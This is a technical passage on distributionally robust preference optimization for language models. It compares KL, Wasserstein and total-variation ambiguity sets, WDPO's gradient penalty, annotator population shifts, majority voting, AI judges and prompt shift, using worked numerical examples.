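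Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe $k$ as a measure of how much the developer trusts the labels. They prove that the exact worst-case loss for logistic regression has a separate term for label uncertainty, which shrinks as $k$ grows. When $k$ is infinite, that term disappears, leaving the average loss plus a standard penalty against overfitting, the radius times the size of the weight vector. No label can then flip at any radius, so changed preferences on the same pairs are outside the ball unless moving the texts can reproduce them.

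Such movements exist when texts can move at finite transport cost. An infinite $k$ guarantees only that the overall shares of the two labels stay fixed. A distribution in the ball can still attach both labels to the same features, because two examples with opposite labels can move to the same point without either label changing. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues go too far when they infer that an infinite $k$ rules this out.

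### When a flip is a swap of two texts

In standard DPO data, the preferred response comes first and the label never varies, so reversing a preference means exchanging the two responses. The ground cost on text then determines how far this exchange moves the example.

Suppose an embedding, a map from text to vectors, gives the prompt the vector $h$ and the two responses the vectors $e_w$ and $e_l$. The record is then the long vector $(h, e_w, e_l)$, and the reversed record is $(h, e_l, e_w)$. The prompt part doesn't change, and each response part moves by the distance between the two responses:

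$$\big\|(h,e_w,e_l)-(h,e_l,e_w)\big\| = \sqrt{\|e_w-e_l\|^2+\|e_l-e_w\|^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\|e_w-e_l\|.$$

For embeddings of length 1, the distance for a swap is $2\sqrt{1-c}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two responses. This distance is 0.45 when the similarity is 0.95 and 1.79 when it is 0.2. The same order-1 radius therefore allows four times as many swaps between near-identical responses as between very different ones.

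This transport cost need not reflect how likely people are to change their minds. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may have almost the same embedding, yet nearly every annotator would choose the same one. Two essays defending opposite political positions may have distant embeddings, even though preferences between them vary widely across populations. The swap encoding therefore gives the first reversal a low cost and the second a high one, the opposite of what a developer worried about changed preferences would want. A separate label with its own cost avoids this, provided that the cost of moving texts is high enough to discourage swaps. Jian and Yang make the cost of any change to the response pair infinite.

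Xu and colleagues encode preference data differently in their theory and their algorithm. The theoretical distribution includes a separate 0-or-1 label, while the algorithm reads records of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The encoding used to define the ball determines which preference reversals move the data only a short Wasserstein distance.

### WDPO penalizes the gradient of the loss

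Solving the dual exactly would require a search, for every training record, over all possible prompts and responses. WDPO, the Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues, uses an approximation for order 2. It minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i) + \rho_o\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2},$$

where the gradient $\nabla_z\ell$ measures how steeply the loss changes as the record changes. The formula follows from a straight-line approximation. If record $i$ moves by a small vector $\delta_i$, its loss rises by about $\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\cdot\delta_i$. The ball requires the average of $\|\delta_i\|^2$ to be at most $\rho_o^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest possible average rise is $\rho_o$ times the square root in the formula, and records with steeper losses move further.

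A model receives each token (a word or part of a word) as an integer, so Xu and colleagues cannot take a gradient with respect to the text itself. They take it with respect to the output of the model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The penalty measures the effect of tiny changes to these vectors. The changed vectors usually match no real token. Replacing one word with another makes a larger change, and the gradient at the original vector may predict its effect badly.

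Label flips don't enter the calculation. The records contain no label coordinate, and even if they did, the loss could not be differentiated with respect to a label that takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$. Swapping the two responses also reverses a preference, but the swap is a long move in embedding space, and the penalty measures only how the loss changes at the very start of that move. The theoretical ball may contain many reversed preferences, but the algorithm never computes the loss on any of them.

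The penalty is also weakest where a reversal would do most harm. By the chain rule, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_z\ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_z m,$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the preferred response. At a margin of 4, a reversed label would add 4 to the loss, but the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is only 0.018. At a margin of zero, a reversal would add nothing and the factor is 0.5.

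On a pair where a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, let $q = \sigma(m)$ be the probability that the model gives to that response. The average of the squared factor is then

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

This expression is lowest at $q = p$, which is where plain DPO puts the model. On the contested pairs of the running example, it is 0.09 at the DPO margin of 2.20 and 0.25 at a margin of zero. If the margin's sensitivity to the embeddings stays the same, the penalty therefore pulls the model towards the label frequencies in the training data and does not push it to allow for different ones. The penalty can reduce overconfidence only by lowering that sensitivity, much as a penalty on the weights does in logistic regression. Any protection that WDPO gives against changed preferences would have to come from this lower sensitivity.

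Xu and colleagues change the penalty again in the code they ran, replacing the square root with the quantity under it so that each record contributes $\rho_o\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2$. They do this because the square root of an average does not split into one term per record, and averages over the few records on each processor are noisy, as in KLDPO. They justify the replacement as an upper bound, since $\sqrt{x} < x$, but this holds only when $x > 1$.

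If the root-mean-square gradient norm is $G$, the implemented penalty is $\rho_o G^2$ instead of $\rho_o G$, so the effective radius in the original formula is $\rho_o G$. The developer therefore doesn't set the radius directly, as with the temperature in KLDPO. At $\rho_o = 0.01$, one of the paper's settings, and a gradient norm of 0.1, the effective radius is 0.001. Small norms are plausible because the DPO coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the gradient. In the paper's LLaMA experiments $\beta$ is 0.01, so at a margin of zero the loss gradient norm exceeds 1 only if the gradient norm of the underlying log-ratio difference is above 200.

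### A radius that shrinks with the data

The theoretical justification for the gradient penalty covers only small balls. Xu and colleagues take it from a theorem by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt. For order 2 and a radius $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the exact worst case equals the average loss plus the gradient term, with an error of order $1/n$. This is as expected from a linear approximation, which ignores curvature terms of order $\rho_n^2$. If the radius is fixed, the error does not shrink as the data grow.

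The shrinking radius also explains why the formula can leave out label flips. With a flip cost of $k$ and a radius of $c/\sqrt{n}$, the order-2 ball allows a share $f$ of flips only if $k\sqrt{f} \le c/\sqrt{n}$. The number of flipped labels, $nf$, is then at most $c^2/k^2$, whatever the size of the dataset. With $c = k = 1$, at most one label can flip, whether the dataset has 10,000 labels or a million. One flip changes the average loss by the margin divided by $n$, which is small enough to be absorbed by the formula's error term.

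A radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ suits sampling error in an average loss, which shrinks at the same rate. It does not suit a difference between annotators and users that does not shrink as $n$ grows. In the running example with $k = 1$, the ball needs a radius of up to 0.39 to contain the deployment distribution, while $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.001 for a million. A developer could run WDPO with $\rho_o$ set to 0.39, but the theorem would no longer connect the penalty with the worst case in a ball of that radius.

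### The effect of dimension

Even without any shift, a Wasserstein ball around the dataset needs a large radius to contain the population that produced it. Every likely comparison in the population must have an observed comparison nearby, and in a space of many dimensions the gaps between data points shrink slowly as data is added. According to the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between a dataset of $n$ points and its population shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for distributions on a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, and in general no other distribution on $n$ points converges faster. The confidence radius that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive for logistic regression also shrinks at this rate once the sample is large.

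The table ignores the constants in front of the rate, so its distances are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Dimension $d$ | $n$ = 10,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 32 times as much |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times as much |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.87 | about $10^{30}$ times as much |

Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real text may fill only a small part of that space, in which case the distance would shrink faster than the full dimension suggests. But even with $d = 10$, a ball around 10,000 comparisons needs a radius of about 0.40 to contain the population, while the gradient penalty is accurate only for a radius of about 0.01. A ball small enough for the theorem behind WDPO is therefore unlikely to contain the training population, let alone a shifted one.

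A ball that contains the population is sufficient for a guarantee about future losses, but it isn't always necessary. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for WDPO of order $n^{-1/4}$, with no dimension in the exponent. The dimension doesn't appear because the bound compares the robust solutions on the dataset and the population at the same radius, which only requires the average worst-case losses of the two to be close.

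Dimension also complicates measuring a shift directly. A developer with a sample of deployment comparisons can compute its Wasserstein distance from the training data by solving a linear program. But in many dimensions, even two samples from the same population would be far apart because their texts differ. The developer can get a baseline by splitting the training data at random into two parts, each as large as the deployment sample, and measuring the distance between them. If one part is much further from the deployment sample than from the other part, the excess is evidence of a real shift.

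## Changed annotator populations

People from different populations rank language models differently. Most studies report these differences as changes in rank, which can't be converted directly into a radius.

### How far preferences differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, so chance may explain part of the regional differences.

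Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a larger comparison of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the UK and US. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruits participants for such studies and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

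Participants in both studies chose their own topics, so the rankings mix differences in preference with differences in prompts. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that older people talked more about elections and travel. But when they compared people who had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, preferences still differed. Ranks are also a poor measure of distance, because a few changed votes can swap two nearly tied models, and two populations can disagree on many comparisons yet rank the models identically.

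The share of reversed labels is more useful, because it gives a Wasserstein radius directly. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety judgments of the same 350 chatbot conversations by 104 US crowd workers, after removing 19 others whose work was poor. The crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. With a label-flip cost of $k$, an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the expert labels needs a radius of up to $0.34k$ to contain the crowd's labels. No KL ball around the expert labels contains the crowd's labels, because each conversation has only one expert label. The conversations were deliberately provocative and were rated for safety, so the 34% may not hold for ordinary preference data.

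### A represented group grows

In the running example, group B supplies 10% of the training labels but makes up 50% of the users. If every record states the annotator's group, the KL divergence of the deployment population from the training population is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

This figure would be the same even if the two groups agreed about everything, because the group labels alone distinguish the two populations. If the records contain only comparisons, the distributions differ only on the contested pairs. These are 30% of the total, so the divergence is $0.3 \times 0.51 = 0.15$ nats.

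If each group's prompts and preferences stay the same, a developer who knows the group shares in training and deployment can calculate an upper limit on the KL radius needed without knowing what any group prefers. This works because leaving the group label out of the records never increases the KL divergence. If a group grows from 1% to 20%, for example, the divergence is at most 0.43 nats.

The share of labels for group A's choice on contested pairs falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This requires flipping 12% of all labels, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance from the training population is at most $0.12k$. The distance from the dataset is up to $0.15k$, as calculated earlier.

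The 0.15-nat radius applies only to a ball around the population, because no KL ball around the dataset contains the deployment distribution. But a ball of that radius around the dataset does contain a reweighted dataset with the deployment proportions. In it, the 300 comparisons won by group B's choice rise from 3% to 15% of the weight, and the 2,700 won by group A's choice fall from 27% to 15%. A model that can't tell the contested pairs apart has the same average loss on this reweighted dataset as in deployment.

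By the $-\ln p$ rule, the same 0.15-nat ball also contains every dataset made by keeping 86% of the comparisons and dropping the rest. Group B supplied 10% of the comparisons, so a ball large enough for group B to grow to half the population also contains a population without group B.

Training responds to the worst-case distribution in the ball, which may not resemble the new population. Suppose annotators mislabelled 2% of the agreed pairs, or 140 comparisons, and plain DPO has matched the label frequencies. The loss is then 3.91 on each mislabelled comparison and 2.30 on each comparison won by group B's choice.

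| Comparisons | Share in training | Worst case at 0.15 nats | Real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mistakes on agreed pairs | 1.4% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 300 won by group B's choice | 3.0% | 8.7% | 15.0% |

More of the added weight goes to the mistakes than to group B's preferences, although the ball contains the real shift.

### A group is absent from the data

If the developer never sampled group B, every training label matches group A's choice on the pairs where the groups disagree. The opposite label then has probability zero in both the dataset and the population that produced it, so a deployment population that includes group B has infinite KL divergence from either one. Sahu and Wells illustrate the problem their robust methods address with a diagram that places the training and deployment populations in separate regions of a space of preferences. Taken literally, the diagram shows a shift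 that no KL or chi-square ball can contain, although they offer methods based on both.

The KL divergence becomes finite if group A is not quite unanimous. Suppose its members choose group B's response 2% of the time, and group B's members choose it 98% of the time. The divergence is then 0.38 nats, and a ball of that radius also contains every distribution formed by keeping 68% of the data and discarding the rest. The only sign of group B's preferences in group A's data would be occasional dissent.

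When group A is unanimous, an order-1 Wasserstein ball still contains the deployment population at a radius of $0.15k$, the same as for the dataset that includes group B. But every pair in the data now has a unanimous result, so the contested pairs can't be identified from the data, and the worst case can again place its flips on pairs the groups agree on.

If only labels can move, exact robust training at this radius gives every pair the same margin, $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. This margin is suited to 15% of a pair's labels reversing, but half the labels on contested pairs reverse. The deployment loss on contested pairs is then 1.03, compared with 2.02 at a margin of 4 and 0.69 at a margin of 0. On agreed pairs, the loss rises from 0.02 at a margin of 4 to 0.16.

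Some preferences are missing from the data even though the people who hold them took part. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, and found wide variation within every country. They then sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security.

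An annotator who would have preferred such an answer has to choose among the others, so the data lacks the comparison that would have revealed the preference. Giving more weight to that annotator's records can't recover that preference. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. An AI judge classified the answers, and it was 80–91% accurate on answers whose values were known.

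### Individuals within a group differ

Individuals can differ in their preferences without any distribution shift. If the users come from the same population as the annotators, the training and deployment distributions are identical, even though no single model suits everyone. In the US sample of Kirk and colleagues, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice from the handful of models shown.

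Changing the mix of groups may not reproduce a shift when members of the same group have different preferences. Suppose the records in the running example state each annotator's age instead of whether they belong to group A or B. Young people supply 80% of the labels, and 95% of them share group A's preferences. Older people supply the other 20%, and 70% of them share those preferences, so 90% of the labels still reflect group A's preferences. Even if every user were old, group A's choice would win 70% of the time on contested pairs. No mixture of the two age groups therefore gives the 50% found in deployment, even though the data includes people with both kinds of preference. The KL ball over comparisons contains this shift at 0.15 nats because it allows label frequencies to change regardless of age.

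*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' labels in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators favoured opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which all preferences were slight. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced most of them to taste or vague prompts. Preferences about the answer's length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

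Such tastes need not follow demographic lines. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites evidence that a rater's earlier annotations or stated values predict new judgements better than demographic labels do. Recruiting experts doesn't remove these differences either, since *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies disagreement among experts and doesn't treat it merely as noise.

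### AI judges as a new population

An AI judge is a language model that labels data in place of a person. Using one replaces the whole annotator population, and the size of the resulting shift depends heavily on the task.

Replacing one AI judge with another can leave most preferences unchanged. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three other models re-annotate 2,400 answers to legal questions and then rebuilt the preference pairs. Of these pairs, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. These reversals correspond to an order-1 Wasserstein radius of $0.012k$. The judges assessed defined properties such as correctness and completeness, which leave less room for taste than an open choice between two answers. On a more open task, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports strong annotation bias that differed between models.

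Replacing people with AI judges can change much more. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares AI judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 samples. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts 50% of the time, and a majority vote of three AI judges agreed 69% (±9 points). If every disagreement were a reversed label, the radius would be $0.5k$ for Claude 4 Sonnet and $0.31k$ for the AI majority vote.

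*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites more favourable earlier work, in which strong AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but adds that even the best judges deviate systematically. High agreement doesn't show that a judge represents the whole population. In the running example, two annotators chosen at random agree on 95% of comparisons, while a judge that always picks group A's choice on contested pairs agrees with a random annotator on 97%. The judge agrees with people more often than a human annotator does, yet using it would remove group B from the data. Only 3% of the labels would change, but the KL radius needed to contain the deployment population would rise from 0.15 nats to infinity.

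Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on a five-point scale, then measured the order-1 Wasserstein distance between each model's ratings and those of different demographic groups. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Models trained to follow instructions were, on average, farther from Black annotators than from White annotators, by the equivalent of moving 19% of the probability one point on the scale. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a weaker pattern for legal judgements of what is reasonable. Models rarely matched a particular group on a given question, but across all questions they were systematically closer to some groups than to others.

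A developer might try to supply a missing group by telling an AI judge to answer as one of its members. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-trained models to answer as Black annotators, the models' ratings moved further from those of real Black annotators. The effect was largest for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the texts 0.052 above the overall average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. These artificial labels can make a KL divergence finite by adding the missing label to the data, but they may attach it to the wrong comparisons.

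*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* proposes a correction for AI-generated preference data. Classifiers estimate how well each training sample fits human preferences, and the method then limits the worst case to the regions of the data most relevant to those preferences. This directs the protection better than a plain ball does, but only towards preferences the classifiers have learned.

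### What majority votes remove

Many datasets include only the majority's choice for each pair, even though several annotators judged it. This was true of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels. The published HelpSteer2 data also left out the pairs with high disagreement.

Majority voting makes a minority look smaller than it is. If three annotators from the running example judge a contested pair, group B's choice wins only when at least two of them belong to group B, which happens 2.8% of the time. The table shows how this changes the radius needed for the 50–50 deployment population, measured from the population of published labels.

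| Published label on each pair | Contested pairs won by group B's choice | KL radius (nats) | Labels to flip | Deployment loss of plain DPO on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's | 10% | 0.15 | 12.0% | 1.20 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.33 | 14.2% | 1.80 |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.51 | 14.7% | 2.38 |
| Group A's choice every time | 0% | infinite | 15.0% | no upper limit |

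Under majority voting, asking more annotators makes the published data less representative of the minority, although the developer has collected more information about it. Between one annotator and five, the required number of flips hardly changes, but the KL radius more than triples. Majority voting also makes the model more confident on contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores and found that it separated the two responses by 1.22 points when annotators disagreed, compared with 1.57 when they agreed.

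### What annotator identifiers add

Annotator identifiers allow a developer to reweight people instead of individual comparisons. In the running example, the developer can reproduce the deployment population by multiplying the weight of each group B record by 5 and each group A record by 0.56. Mistakes on agreed pairs don't gain weight as a class, because the weights depend on who supplied the label and not on the loss.

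Adding a group label to the records does not have this effect within a plain KL ball. The required radius rises from 0.15 to 0.51 nats, and a ball of that size includes the distribution left by keeping any 60% of the data. The label helps when it defines the set of distributions. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way, considering only mixtures of the recorded groups.

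Identifiers also make it possible to see who loses when the annotators change, even if average welfare rises. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 randomly chosen White Americans select a model for everyone. This group's choices gave higher average welfare across the whole population than those of a representative sample of 100, but left non-White participants worse off.

A developer needs many choices from each person, or many people judging the same pair, to find groups that nobody recorded. The Community Alignment dataset, released with Zhang, Milli and colleagues' study, has a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, against 19 in PRISM. It has 2,582 prompts with judgments from at least 10 people each. If 10 annotators from the running example judged a contested pair, both labels would appear 65% of the time. With 104 annotators, as in DICES, both would almost always appear, and a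 KL ball with a radius of roughly 0.15 nats around those data could contain the deployment population's preferences on the same pairs. But 10,000 labels would then cover only 96 pairs.

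## New prompts and new responses

A pure prompt shift changes which prompts occur but not the preferences between any two responses to a given prompt. This is a case of covariate shift, which *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outcomes for each input unchanged. In a preference comparison, the inputs are the prompt and both responses, and the outcome is the label, so new responses to old prompts are also a covariate shift.

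### When a prompt shift does no harm

Take a pair on which a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response. If the model gives that response a win probability of $q = \sigma(m)$, its expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the loss that remains because annotators disagree. The second is the KL divergence between the annotators' label distribution and the model's, which is zero when $q = p$. A model that matches the annotators on every pair therefore has the lowest possible loss under every mix of prompts. Tian (2024) gives this argument for likelihood-based training in general in *Lecture 3* and traces it to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000).

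Robust training can't improve on such a model if the ambiguity set contains only changes of prompts, because every other model does at least as badly under each distribution in the set, and therefore in the worst case. A pure prompt shift does harm only if the model can't represent the preferences, was trained on too little data to learn them, or wasn't trained on the relevant prompts.

Suppose coding prompts make up 5% of the training data and 30% of the prompts in deployment. On coding prompts, 80% of annotators prefer the shorter answer, while on all other prompts 80% prefer the longer one. A model that can't take the topic into account has to apply the same margin in favour of longer answers to every prompt.

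| Model | Loss with 5% coding | Loss with 30% coding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate margins for coding and other prompts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One margin, trained on the 5% mix | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| One margin, trained on the 30% mix | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The model with separate margins does no worse when the mix changes. The model with one margin then has a higher loss than an untrained model, whose loss is 0.69. Training the one-margin model on the deployment mix helps, but much less than letting it distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

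Researchers disagree about how often DPO is in this position. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the DPO objective as a sum of KL terms, one for each compared pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs. The weights don't matter if the model can bring every term to zero, but otherwise they determine which preferences it fits less well. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that large modern models are flexible enough to make the problem approximately well specified.

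Under that assumption, Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm beats plain likelihood training by more than a constant factor. Up to constants and a logarithm, the excess loss in deployment is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one comparison reveals about the model's parameters under the training and deployment mixes. For the model with separate margins, the trace is $0.7/0.95 + 0.3/0.05 = 6.7$, compared with 2 if the mix had not changed. Coding prompts account for 6 of the 6.7. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, labelling another 500 coding comparisons would lower this error by 45%. Giving the existing coding comparisons more weight would not lower it at all, because the coding margin already depends on them alone.

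The proof requires a fixed list of parameters, enough data, and a loss with a single minimum. A language model with billions of parameters does not clearly meet these conditions. Ge and colleagues also cite a proof that plain training is suboptimal for some more flexible models.

### A familiar topic becomes more common

If the coding share rises from 5% to 30% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is

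$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.95} = 0.32 \text{ nats},$$

and the total variation distance is 0.25. A KL ball of this radius around the dataset contains the reweighted dataset, in which each coding comparison has 6 times its original weight and every other comparison 0.74 times. The reweighted dataset is a good substitute for the deployment distribution as long as the 500 coding comparisons are typical of the coding questions to come. But the same ball lets any 100 comparisons rise from 1% of the weight to 17%, whatever they are about.

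A developer who can see the deployment prompts doesn't need a ball. Cai and colleagues use unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate how much more common each kind of input is in deployment than in training, then weight the training examples accordingly. Their method is for optimization problems with uncertain costs, but the same weighting works for preference data. In the example, the developer only has to count coding prompts in the usage logs. Weighting makes the estimate noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 4,300 equally weighted ones.

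Topic shares also give a lower limit on the KL radius, because sorting prompts into categories never increases the divergence. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyses the Human Preference 140K dataset from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The dataset covers votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and tags each prompt by language and by whether it involves code or mathematics. A developer could get a lower limit by applying the same tags to a product's traffic and comparing the shares.

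Existing preference datasets differ noticeably. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares 41,787 conversations from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) and Community Alignment, keeping only conversations in which users make claims. Factual claims dominate HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morality, relationships and the user's self-image. Users' claims about their own actions and work appear in 48% to 69% of the conversations, depending on the dataset. That difference alone implies a KL divergence of at least 0.09 nats between the datasets with the lowest and highest shares.

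Individual users differ much more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) modelled the topics of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found one whose prompts formed four main clusters, mostly about history and government, and another whose prompts formed more than 20. If all of a user's prompts are on topics that make up 2% of the training data, a KL ball needs a radius of at least 3.9 nats to contain that user's prompt distribution. These studies compare datasets or users with each other, but not a training set with the traffic of a deployed product, which usually only its developer can see.

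### Languages and tasks missing from the data

If 20% of deployment prompts are in a language that the training data lacks, no KL ball around the training data contains the deployment distribution. A few examples in that language make the required radius finite but do not solve the problem. Suppose the language makes up 0.1% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. Raising its share to 20% requires a radius of 0.88 nats, and ten comparisons then carry a fifth of the weight. The weighted dataset has an effective sample size of only about 250, and a mistake in any of the ten has 200 times its normal influence.

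A Wasserstein ball with a small radius may include a shift to a new language if the embedding places translations close together. Shifts to new tasks are harder to include. For example, when a model works as an agent, people may judge a long sequence of searches, edits and tool calls, and a dataset of single answers may contain nothing close to it.

A shift outside every KL ball is not always harmful. The bound of Ge and colleagues requires the training data to reveal the parameters that deployment prompts depend on, but not to include every such prompt. A model that learned from English comparisons that users want code that runs may apply this to questions in Spanish. Jin and colleagues' five maths tests included problems translated into Spanish, and their robust method did at least as well as its non-robust counterpart on all five. Their reweighting adds no Spanish to the training data,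 so containment in a KL ball can't explain the result.

The more direct remedy is to collect the missing comparisons. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects French-language prompts and preferences from users, and proposes using the data for DPO and for studying what people ask.

### Total variation training against prompt shift

Mandal and colleagues aim to protect against changes in prompts, but for reward models and DPO, their total variation ball is over whole comparisons, not just prompts. The extra weight in each batch can therefore go to any comparison with a high loss, whatever its prompt.

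In the coding example, a total variation ball of radius 0.25 is just large enough to contain the real shift. For the model with one margin, however, every comparison won by the shorter answer has the highest loss, and most of these comparisons are not about coding, so the worst case raises the coding share only from 5% to 9%. Exact robust training lowers the margin from 1.21 to 0.08, while the best margin for the deployment mix is 0.49.

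Their method for reinforcement learning is closer to the stated goal. For each prompt in a batch, the current model writes a new response and an already trained reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then gives more weight to prompts with low scores. This step uses no preference labels, so only the prompts shift.

Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback preference dataset. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model ranks answers known to be better above worse ones. They tested the DPO models on held-out Unified-Feedback data and two other preference sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

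| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model's best average is only 0.6 points higher than with standard training, which is about the size of the uncertainty between runs. It gained 4.6 points on the reasoning questions but lost 2.5 on the difficult chat questions. Its accuracy collapsed between radii of 0.2 and 0.4, and a developer would have to choose a radius in that range to cover the coding example.

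The DPO results are better, but protection against prompt shift doesn't explain all of them. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback, where the prompts did not shift, rose by 3.6 points at a radius of 1. At that radius, the worst case puts all of each batch's weight on the comparison with the highest loss. Concentrating on difficult comparisons may have helped this training run for reasons unrelated to prompt shift.

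Reinforcement learning with a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on the RewardBench reasoning questions from 45.9% to 55.9%. This was a single run, and the gain nearly vanished at radii from 0.2 to 0.6 before returning at 1.0. The test sets also differ from the training data in their responses and annotators, and Mandal and colleagues did not measure the total variation distance between the two. The results therefore don't show which radius a given prompt shift requires.

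### Varying the prompts but not the labels

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops marginal DRO, which allows the inputs to shift but keeps the distribution of labels for each input fixed. The developer chooses a minimum share of the data, $\alpha_0$, and the method minimizes the worst average loss over all subpopulations of inputs at least that large. Joint DRO also uses subpopulations above a minimum size, but defines them by inputs and labels together.

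Marginal DRO first averages the loss over the labels that each input could receive, then looks for the worst inputs:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]-\eta\big)_+\Big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the prompt and both responses, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Joint DRO uses the same formula with the individual loss $\ell$ in place of its average $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$. The worst case under joint DRO is therefore at least as severe and can consist mostly of unusual labels.

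In the coding example, each coding prompt must be able to reach 6 times its original weight, so $\alpha_0$ has to be one sixth. The table shows what exact training would do to the model with one margin.

| Training | Margin for longer answers | Loss with 30% coding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Joint DRO, $\alpha_0 = 1/6$ | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total variation ball over comparisons, radius 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
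| Marginal DRO, $\alpha_0 = 1/6$ | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Marginal DRO finds the best single margin for deployment without any information that coding will grow. Joint DRO learns nothing, because its worst subpopulation contains only people who prefer the answer that the model ranks lower.

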